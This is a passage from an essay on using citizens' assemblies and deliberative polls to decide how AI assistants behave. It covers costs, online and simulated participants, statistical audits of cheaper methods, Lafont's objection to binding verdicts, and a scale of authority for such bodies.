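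The cheapest option in the table is a single poll for the whole European Union, but EuroPolis averaged only 13 participants per country. That is enough to estimate European opinion but far too few to compare Greeks with Germans. The European Commission's own panels are smaller. Its panel on the budget had 150 members from all 27 countries, an average of between five and six per country, according to its *Citizens deliver final recommendations for the New EU Budget*. A company that wants one setting for its assistant throughout Europe might need only the overall figure, but one that adapts its assistant to each country would need national figures.

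Finding people to run the deliberations may be harder than finding the money. The OECD counted 716 deliberative processes over 45 years, with a peak of 62 in 2021. From 2021 to 2023 there were 148, on subjects ranging from housing to climate change, and only 45 were national. The European plan would need three assemblies of four topics in each country, or 81 national assemblies every three years. That is almost twice as many as all OECD countries together held from 2021 to 2023, and organisers would have to train many more facilitators to avoid lowering the quality. Democracy International lists only six European Commission panels since 2022, on subjects such as food waste and virtual worlds.

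### Cheaper ways to deliberate

A permanent organisation can spread its costs over many deliberations. Česnulaitytė expects a single panel to cost less when it belongs to a standing institution. According to the OECD, the number of such arrangements rose from 22 in 2020 to 41 in 2023. New America reports that Boulder, Colorado, has tried to cut the cost of its first assembly by training its own staff and getting help from universities.

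In the Irish accounts, pay made up about 36 per cent of the recorded cost of the five assemblies, so even if a permanent staff halved it, the total would fall by only 18 per cent. A standing office would still have to recruit and house new members each time. It could keep the same members for years, but they would gradually become experts and stop resembling the public, so it makes more sense to keep the staff permanently than the members.

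Meeting online saves on travel and hotels. *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* describes a trial between July and November 2025 in which Nesta, a British innovation foundation, randomly assigned 280 people to 36 workshops on AI in public services. Half the workshops met in person and half online, with the same three-and-a-half-hour programme and core team of facilitators. Participants enjoyed the in-person workshops slightly more, rating them 9.26 out of 10 against 8.75 for the online ones. Nesta found no significant difference between the two formats in the quality of deliberation or in how far attitudes moved.

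This is encouraging for deliberative polls, which depend on the change in attitudes. But the average score for quality was 4.76 out of 5, which left little room for either format to do better. Nesta argues that any difference the trial missed is probably smaller than the gap in enjoyment, but a trial can detect a difference in one measure and miss an equally large difference in a noisier one. The workshops lasted half a day, so they can't show whether online groups would stay together through months of meetings. Nesta offers to run such workshops for clients on its own platform, and gives no figure for the saving.

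Meeting online makes it harder to keep members from consulting AI. Supervised local rooms linked by video would reduce that risk and still avoid most of the hotel bills.

Organisers can also hold deliberations on fewer questions. A question is worth including if the answer would change what an AI system does, if a mistake would matter, and if ordinary surveys are likely to give the wrong answer. Organisers can judge the first two in advance, but the third is difficult because even a large majority in a survey can disappear after deliberation, as some large majorities within the parties did over the weekend of America in One Room.

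The list should include some questions on which AI models agree, as well as questions on which they disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that disagreement between models reveals weak points in a rulebook. Among the scenarios that divided OpenAI's models most, all five of the models they tested failed to comply with the Model Spec in 9.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent where the models disagreed least. But a list chosen only by disagreement would leave out every question on which all the models share the same bias, where an outside check is most valuable.

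### Simulated participants

A language model can play a dozen citizens and write out their discussion in minutes, at almost no cost. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tests a version that still begins with a real person. An AI agent interviews her about an issue and then argues on her behalf in a discussion with other agents, while another AI model drafts and revises the policy.

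In the main experiment, 746 Americans helped to divide budgets for AI safety between four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. Each person tried three processes in random order and rated them out of 10 at the end:

| Process | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Speaking for oneself in a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Sending an AI agent to speak | 6.9 |
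| Giving one's views to a single AI model, which wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and speaking for oneself, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68 per cent matches the results of the questionnaire participants completed after each process, and is the highest of three results for satisfaction. Agents closed about 58 per cent of the gap in the final comparison of all three processes, and about 40 per cent in ratings during the discussions.

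A person can also be satisfied with an agent that reaches a different conclusion than she would have. Participants generally thought their agents had represented their opinions accurately, but those were the opinions they held at the interview, before anyone had challenged them. Even the people who spoke for themselves talked only with AI agents, so the experiment produced no budgets from human deliberation to compare with the agents' budgets.

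Other experiments in the same paper give reasons for caution. In 1,000 discussions, agents representing simulated people drafted policies on groups of AI systems working together, and they reached agreement at the earliest possible round. Anthis and colleagues therefore had agents divide budgets instead, where one priority can gain only if another loses. In 5,947 of those discussions, agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Agents running on Anthropic's model had more influence than the others, and those running on Mistral's had less. If real people used such a system, someone who knew how to instruct her agent, or had access to a better model, could have more influence than her neighbour.

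Anthis and colleagues want agents to amplify human input rather than replace it, and they hope to use them on subjects too technical or confidential for most people to discuss directly. Agents could be useful there, but they can't supply a reference independent of AI. They could still help prepare a deliberation, for instance by showing organisers which objections a briefing fails to answer. Researchers could also have agents predict a deliberative poll's results beforehand and keep the predictions sealed until it ends. A long record of accurate predictions would be a reason to use agents on questions that no mini-public will ever consider.

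### Auditing a cheap method

Organisers can use a cheap method on every question and check a random sample of the results, rather than deciding once whether to trust the method. It could be a survey, a set of simulated participants or a larger version of Hitzig and colleagues' project. The larger project would cover many questions, but its results would need checking. About 17 people rated each prompt in the original, so if they had voted yes or no, the margin of error for one prompt would have been about 24 points.

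Suppose it produces estimates of public support on 1,000 questions. The organisers then draw 65 of the questions at random and hold deliberations on them. For each one, the error is the cheap estimate minus the result after deliberation. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin on the average error is

1.96 × 10 ÷ √65 ≈ 2.4 points

If the cheap method overstates support by an average of 4 points in the sample, its average overstatement across all 1,000 questions is probably between 1.6 and 6.4 points. The organisers can subtract 4 points from every estimate to correct the overall bias.

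But the corrected estimate for any single question is still imprecise. If errors follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of them lie within 20 points of the average error. Suppose the cheap method finds 56 per cent support for telling the family about failing memory, a question that was not in the audited sample. The corrected estimate is 52 per cent, but the result of a deliberation could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 72. Auditing more questions would give a more precise estimate of the average error, but it would not narrow this range, which depends on how much the cheap method's errors vary from question to question.

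The audit can also estimate how often the cheap method picks the wrong side. If it is wrong on 13 of the 65 questions, the estimated error rate is 20 per cent, give or take about 10 points. A developer might accept that rate for the tone of a chatbot's jokes but not for decisions about calling the police.

The sample has to be random, and the organisers should draw it only after they have all the cheap method's answers, so that nobody can take extra care over the 65 questions in it. They can still hold deliberations on especially important questions, but they should keep those results out of the average. If someone chose a question because surveys seemed likely to get it wrong, including its error would make the cheap method look worse than it is.

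Using small juries for the deliberations would also make the cheap method look less accurate than it is. When a result is near 50 per cent, random selection alone gives a jury of 34 a standard deviation of about 8.6 points. If the observed errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the cheap method contributes only √(10² − 8.6²), or about 5 points, and the juries contribute the rest. With 400 people in groups of ten, and the same modest similarity within groups as before, random selection would contribute only about 3 points.

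Deliberating on 65 scattered questions would also be expensive, because each might need its own briefing and experts. Organisers could instead draw twelve topics at random and hold deliberations on five or six questions within each. However, errors on the same topic tend to be similar, so the 65 questions would provide less information than 65 independent ones. If the correlation between errors within a topic were 0.3, they would provide only as much as about 28 independent questions, and the margin on the average error would grow from 2.4 to 3.7 points.

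The European budget would also be enough for twelve topics. For about €44 million a year, each of the 27 countries could run such an audit every three years, provided the assemblies asked their members to answer fixed questions as well as make recommendations. The most important questions would still need their own deliberations.

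## Should the result bind people who did not deliberate?

Suppose a deliberative poll asks whether an AI assistant should tell the family when a user's memory is failing, and the poll goes as well as anyone could hope. The sample matches the public, rival organisers agree on the briefing, and no member consults AI. Support for telling the family rises from 52 to 60 per cent, and the legislature proposes requiring this of every AI assistant in the country. A woman who was not invited and still thinks the assistant should keep quiet may ask why 400 strangers should decide for her.

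The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that the result should not bind people who did not deliberate. Her objection applies even if the sample is representative and the briefings are balanced, so better methods would not answer it.

### Lafont's argument

People who want to give mini-publics power can argue that these groups decide well or that they resemble the public. If the aim is good decisions, a cross-section of the public is not obviously the best group to choose. Organisers might get better decisions by adding foreign experts or by excluding anyone with a stake in the question, as courts do when they select jurors. The argument from quality also seems to count against elections, because if uninformed opinion deserves no special hearing, it is hard to see why the public should vote.

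The appeal to resemblance seems more democratic, and most of Lafont's argument is directed at it:

1. Before deliberating, a good random sample holds the same range of views as the public.
2. Deliberation changes the members' views, which is its purpose.
3. The rest of the public has not deliberated, so its views stay as they were.
4. The members' final views are therefore no longer the public's, and anyone who presents them as the voice of the people is usurping that voice.
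5. The members also disagree with each other at the end, and an outsider cannot tell whether she would have joined the majority or the minority.
6. She has no reason to expect the decision to fit her own values, so obeying it is blind deference.
7. People who have to defer blindly do not govern themselves.

Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, explains that a person defers blindly when she has no reason to expect the decisions to match her aims, whether or not she knows the details. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but someone who follows her party's advice on a tax bill she hasn't read does not, because she chose a party that shares her aims. Deference can be blind even when a person consents to it, since she can freely agree to obey decisions that may go against everything she values.

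### How blind is the deference?

Steps 1 to 4 are hard to dispute, but step 6 is too strong. If 60 per cent of a good sample end up in favour of telling the family, a randomly chosen outsider would have had about a 60 per cent chance of reaching the same view if they had deliberated. That is only a weak reason to expect agreement.

Robert Goodin imagines a citizen who defers to majorities because of a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each person her way as often as possible. In her reply to Goodin, Lafont agrees that this citizen is not deferring blindly. Someone who accepts an assembly's verdict because she would probably have joined its majority seems to be in the same position.

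The strength of this reason depends on the size of the majority. At 51 per cent it is hardly better than a coin toss, but it is strong when 33 of 34 people agree, as they did about creating health records in Manchester. It also depends on what the outsider knows about herself. A woman who is hiding a diagnosis from a controlling son knows that her situation is unusual, so she can infer little from the average about what she would have concluded. The charge of blind deference therefore fails as a general claim, but it remains serious for people with reason to think they differ from the majority.

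Organisers could help outsiders by reporting final opinions separately for people who started on each side. In a poll of 400, 192 members would have started in favour of keeping quiet. If 110 still held that view at the end, an outsider who shares it would learn that most people who started where she did heard the arguments and were not persuaded. If most had switched, she would have some reason to think she would have switched too.

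### Fishkin's reply

Fishkin answers that outsiders need not defer blindly, because a well-run deliberation produces reasons they can examine. In 2011 the Japanese government was considering replacing its pension system with individual investment funds. Support for the change fell from 69 per cent to 29 per cent in a deliberative poll, mainly because participants did not want to bear the investment risk. Anyone in Japan could understand that reason. The government had to choose a policy, and Fishkin asks whether it should have listened to the majority before people had thought about the risk or the majority after. He compares listening to the earlier majority with asking a jury to vote before the trial.

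Lafont replies that a citizen who checks the reasons and agrees with them is trusting herself, not the mini-public. If the reasons persuade most people, an ordinary vote will produce the same decision. A binding verdict therefore changes the outcome only when most people aren't persuaded, and then it imposes the decision on people who reject it. She applies this to the philosopher Philip Pettit's proposal that a commission including ordinary citizens oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians can't exploit public anger after a terrible crime. Lafont thinks they still could, because nobody would have persuaded the public. In most of Europe, by contrast, campaigning to bring back the death penalty would achieve little because the public has settled the question for itself.

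Her reply is strongest when there is time to persuade people, and weaker when somebody has to decide even though most people will never look at the reasons.

Fishkin regards mini-publics as second best to a "Deliberation Day", a paid public holiday on which the whole country would deliberate in local groups. Lafont has no objection to second-best methods that bring a country closer to that goal, but she thinks letting a few people decide for everyone moves it further away. Fishkin argues that her objection also applies to her own theory, because it relies partly on the right to challenge laws in court, which very few citizens ever use. Lafont answers that even the losing side in a court case receives published reasons, which it can use to reopen the debate. A government could likewise require an assembly to publish its reasons and allow people to challenge them.

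### Advisers and taking turns

Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren propose a more modest use, in which voters without an opinion on a referendum question could follow a mini-public's recommendation, since nobody has time to study every question. In *Can deliberative minipublics address the cognitive challenges of democratic citizenship?*, Warren and Gastil call mini-publics used this way "trusted information proxies".

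Lafont objects that voters who follow a mini-public's recommendation would be deferring blindly unless the mini-public was unanimous. They could also distort the result. A proposal that would have received 65 per cent of the vote might get 80 per cent, making its opponents look like a fringe. But without a recommendation, many of these voters would follow an advertisement or stay at home, and neither would make the result a better record of public support. Ballangé (2024) argues that trust in a recommendation is justified only if the deliberation was open to the public throughout and members can justify the outcome to people who were not there. The French climate convention did not meet the first condition, because it closed some of its meetings to keep lobbyists away.

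Landemore defends assemblies differently. A symposium on her book *Open Democracy* sums up its ideal as "representing and being represented in turn". On this view, someone outside the assembly doesn't need its members to share her opinions, because she is as likely to be chosen next time as they were this time.

How much that reassures her depends on her chance of being selected. In a town of 20,000 adults, a new 40-member assembly every year would seat 2,000 people over fifty years, or one adult in ten. Over the same period, a yearly assembly of 100 in a country of four million adults would seat one in 800, and a global assembly with 1,000 new members a year would seat fewer than one in 100,000. Taking turns is a realistic ideal for Snohomish County's use of AI, but not for rules that apply to a chatbot's users worldwide. Lafont also argues that citizens who must defer to randomly chosen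 groups may have political equality but still lack control over what is decided.

### Evidence without obedience

The argument has little force against mini-publics that bind nobody, and Lafont recommends several uses for them. A minority can use one to show that people came round to its view after hearing the evidence. When a mini-public agrees with general opinion but the law differs from both, campaigners can use its result to show that the public's view is not just a product of ignorance. Her example is background checks for gun buyers in the United States, which 85 per cent of the population supported but the legislature would not pass. A mini-public can also alert people to a subject on which they have no opinion yet, such as gene editing.

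All these uses depend on the difference between considered and existing opinion, which is also what makes a binding verdict objectionable. The objection therefore does not apply to a test such as DeliberationBench, provided nobody misdescribes the result. A developer may report that, after deliberating, 60 per cent of a sample favoured telling the family, but not that 60 per cent of the public want this.

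With AI, however, evidence can become a rule without anyone passing a law. If a company trains its assistant to follow the poll, the assistant will tell families about failing memory even in the homes of people who would never have agreed. A regulator that fined companies for departing from deliberative results would have a similar effect. Companies can reduce the problem by using the result only as a default that users can change, but an elderly man and his daughter may want different settings, and the company then has to decide whose choice counts.

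### What outsiders accept

Surveys can show whether people would accept an assembly's decision, though, as Lafont points out, not whether they ought to. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish citizens for their opinion on a universal basic income of €200 a week. The participants then read an invented account of how Ireland had decided the matter. The decision always went against the participant, because people who get what they want tend to find any procedure fair. The accounts varied at random in whether parliament or a referendum made the decision, and in whether a citizens' assembly had made a recommendation beforehand. These are the average ratings out of 10, calculated from the published estimates:

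| Final decision | Assembly's recommendation | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament | No assembly | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| Parliament | Followed | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Parliament | Overruled | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Referendum | No assembly | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Referendum | Followed | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Referendum | Overruled | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Across both kinds of final decision, an assembly raised perceived fairness by 0.96 points if its recommendation was followed and by 0.45 if it was overruled. It raised acceptance by 0.58 points if the recommendation was followed, but had no clear effect on acceptance if it was overruled. A referendum raised both measures more than an assembly did, fairness by about 1.5 points and acceptance by about 1.2.

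Germann and colleagues conclude that assemblies help mostly when decision-makers honour their recommendations, but whether the assembly agreed with the participant could also explain the result. The final decision went against every participant, so the assembly had always disagreed with her when its recommendation was followed and agreed with her when it was overruled. A supporter of basic income may accept defeat more easily after hearing that well-informed citizens rejected it, whether or not she cares about parliament honouring assemblies. The experiment also never gave the assembly the last word, so it provides no direct evidence on how people would react to a binding verdict.

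Acceptance also depends on who sits in the assembly. Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* reports a second Irish experiment, with 1,308 people, which kept the basic income question and had parliament decide every time. An assembly that closely matched the population raised both fairness and acceptance by about 60 per cent of a standard deviation. The gain was about half as large when people who disagreed with the participant on the issue were over-represented by 5 percentage points, and it disappeared at 20 points. Over-representing graduates by 5 points also roughly halved the gain in fairness.

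A bias of five points is very small for a real assembly. A random group of 99 from an evenly divided public would be off by at least that much about a third of the time, even if nobody refused an invitation. But Germann's participants read the exact figures, which few people see for a real assembly.

An experiment during Luxembourg's 2022 citizens' assembly on climate tested whether facts about the members affected people's willingness to accept recommendations. About 2,250 residents took part. Some read only a short description of the assembly, while the others also read one of six true facts about its members, for instance that 40 per cent had a master's degree, compared with 30 per cent of the population. All then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to accept recommendations from such an assembly. None of the facts made a significant difference overall.

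The researchers found differences when they divided people by their earlier opinion of the assembly. Sceptics became about half a point more accepting when they learned that the assembly had the right share of Luxembourg nationals. Enthusiasts became less accepting when they learned that it had too few people with little education, too many government supporters or too many people with pro-climate views. These four results are only suggestive, because none would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the twelve comparisons made (six facts in each of two groups). The overall effect may have been weaker in Luxembourg because the assembly had not yet made its recommendations, so nobody had lost anything, whereas Germann's participants had just read that a biased assembly had helped to defeat them.

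People in other countries may start out less trusting than the Irish. *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* reports that respondents in three American states were on average unsure about mini-publics or inclined to distrust them, and that explaining how they were designed did not help. Ballangé (2025), in *The Trust-Building Use of Minipublics in Times of Democratic Crisis*, argues that mini-publics depend on people already trusting the institutions that authorise and respond to them. In Germann and colleagues' experiment, however, the gains came mainly from people who distrusted politicians. Those people may have welcomed the assembly as a check on parliament, so they would not necessarily welcome one that an AI company had set up to advise itself.

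### When everyone gets a vote

A referendum after the assembly removes most of Lafont's objection, because people who did not deliberate can reject the recommendation. In British Columbia, assembly members voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote. In the referendum of May 2005, 57.69 per cent of voters supported it, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts. The government had required 60 per cent, so the proposal failed. In a second referendum four years later, support fell to 39.09 per cent.

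About 95 per cent of the assembly's members supported the change, 38 points more than the share of voters who supported it in 2005. Some of that gap may come from who volunteered for the assembly, but most of it probably comes from what the members learned over months of meetings. The gap shows how far considered opinion can move from the opinion of people who have not deliberated. A binding verdict would have matched the majority of voters in 2005 and gone against a large majority in 2009. Fishkin thinks the recommendation carried less weight than it might have because few people understood how the assembly had reached it.

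In Ireland, by contrast, after the citizens' assembly of 2016–2018 recommended liberalising abortion law, about two thirds of voters approved the necessary constitutional change in May 2018. A survey cited by Germann and colleagues found that around two thirds of Irish voters had heard of the assembly, and that about half could identify basic features such as random selection.

Two cases are too few to show that publicity explains the different results. The Irish had argued about abortion for decades, while few people have strong feelings about how to count votes. Ireland also required only a simple majority, and the British Columbia proposal would have passed under that rule in 2005. The Irish result also does not show that the assembly persuaded anyone, since opinion may already have changed. But the vote did give the new law authority that the assembly's 99 members could not have provided.

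In a referendum about AI, voters can ask a chatbot how to vote, possibly one made by a company with an interest in the outcome. Neither country had to consider this problem. The referendum would give authority to the decision, but only the assembly's result could serve as a reference independent of AI. Officials should publish the two results separately.

### People without an assembly or a majority

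People in other countries who use the same AI system can't vote in a national referendum, and most of those countries have never held an assembly on AI. GLOBALCIT's *Representing European citizens* raises a similar problem about a proposed citizens' assembly for the European Union. If the assembly could overrule the elected parliament, nearly all Europeans would lose even their indirect say.

Company staff, rather than an elected body, often decide a chatbot's rules, so an assembly that took over some of those decisions would not take a vote away from anyone. Lafont allows that mini-publics may share power with institutions that citizens do not directly control, such as courts, without making a political system less democratic. But an assembly made up only of Irish members would not make the rules democratic for a user in Kenya. The company might even find it easier to defend a rule abroad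 by calling it the people's choice. It would be better to put the same question to mini-publics in several countries and publish the results separately. Where the results differed, the company could vary the assistant's behaviour by country, within each country's laws.

Minorities can have too little say even in a perfectly representative assembly. Suppose people with early dementia make up 2 per cent of a population. If 20 per cent of them favour telling the family, compared with 60 per cent of everyone else, total support is 0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 60 = 59.2 per cent. The people most affected by the rule lower the result by less than one percentage point. Lafont holds that majority support cannot by itself justify a decision about fundamental rights, and that people must be able to contest such decisions on their merits. Even a well-informed majority verdict should therefore not settle whether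 an assistant may disclose someone's medical condition against her wishes.

### Which AI decisions suit an assembly?

Assemblies are best suited to questions about what a society values and how much risk it will accept. For example, members could decide how many false alarms to accept for each case of serious harm that an assistant prevents. They have time to think about this question, and no expert can answer it for them.

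Deliberative bodies are badly suited to finding out why an AI system failed. Investigators may need an answer within hours, the work requires specialist knowledge, and some of the details could help an attacker. Members also lack the time to choose a response during an emergency. But they could decide beforehand what officials may do, such as whether a regulator may shut down an assistant that thousands of disabled people rely on, and judge afterwards whether officials kept to those limits.

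### A scale of authority

A government or company does not have to choose between ignoring a result and obeying it. There are at least four levels of authority it could give to a mini-public:

| Level | What happens to the result | Who has the last word | What it requires | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence | Others may use it or ignore it | Whoever decides now | Published methods and percentages | DeliberationBench |
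| 2. Duty to explain | The decision-maker adopts it or gives reasons for departing from it | Whoever decides now | A deadline, and someone to check the reasons | Snohomish County |
| 3. Referendum trigger | It goes to a public vote | The voters | A defined electorate and a threshold fixed in advance | British Columbia |
| 4. Binding rule | It takes effect | The mini-public | A mandate from an elected body, a narrow question, a right of appeal and an expiry date | South Korea's nuclear reactors |

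The examples do not fit perfectly. Snohomish County's council promised to respond, which is slightly less than promising to explain every departure, and in South Korea the government still had to act on the citizens' recommendation.

A duty to explain is the most useful level for most AI questions. It leaves the decision with people whom voters, courts or customers can hold to account, but makes it harder for them to drop inconvenient proposals quietly. Germann and colleagues cite a count in which the French government rejected 53 per cent of the climate convention's recommendations and modified another 37 per cent. Nobody can tell from those percentages whether it had good reasons. It is unclear whether explanations would satisfy the public. Researchers could test this by repeating the Irish experiment and adding a version in which parliament overrules the assembly and explains why.

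A referendum trigger makes sense for national laws on AI, but rarely for a company's rules. There is no worldwide electorate, and a vote among a chatbot's users would leave out people who choose not to use it.

Binding rules are defensible only for narrow questions where a decision is needed soon, a large majority agrees and no minority's basic rights are at stake. Lafont would not accept such a rule just because parliament could revoke it, since in theory people can also revoke a dictator's powers. But parliaments already let regulators settle many details that voters never examine. If that is acceptable, it is hard to object to an assembly setting a two-year rule on how often an AI assistant must remind people that it is not human.

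The question about failing memory belongs lower on the scale. A 60 per cent result would be a good reason to ask a company why its assistant keeps quiet. The company could answer that most people with early dementia want it to, and a regulator should be free to accept this.
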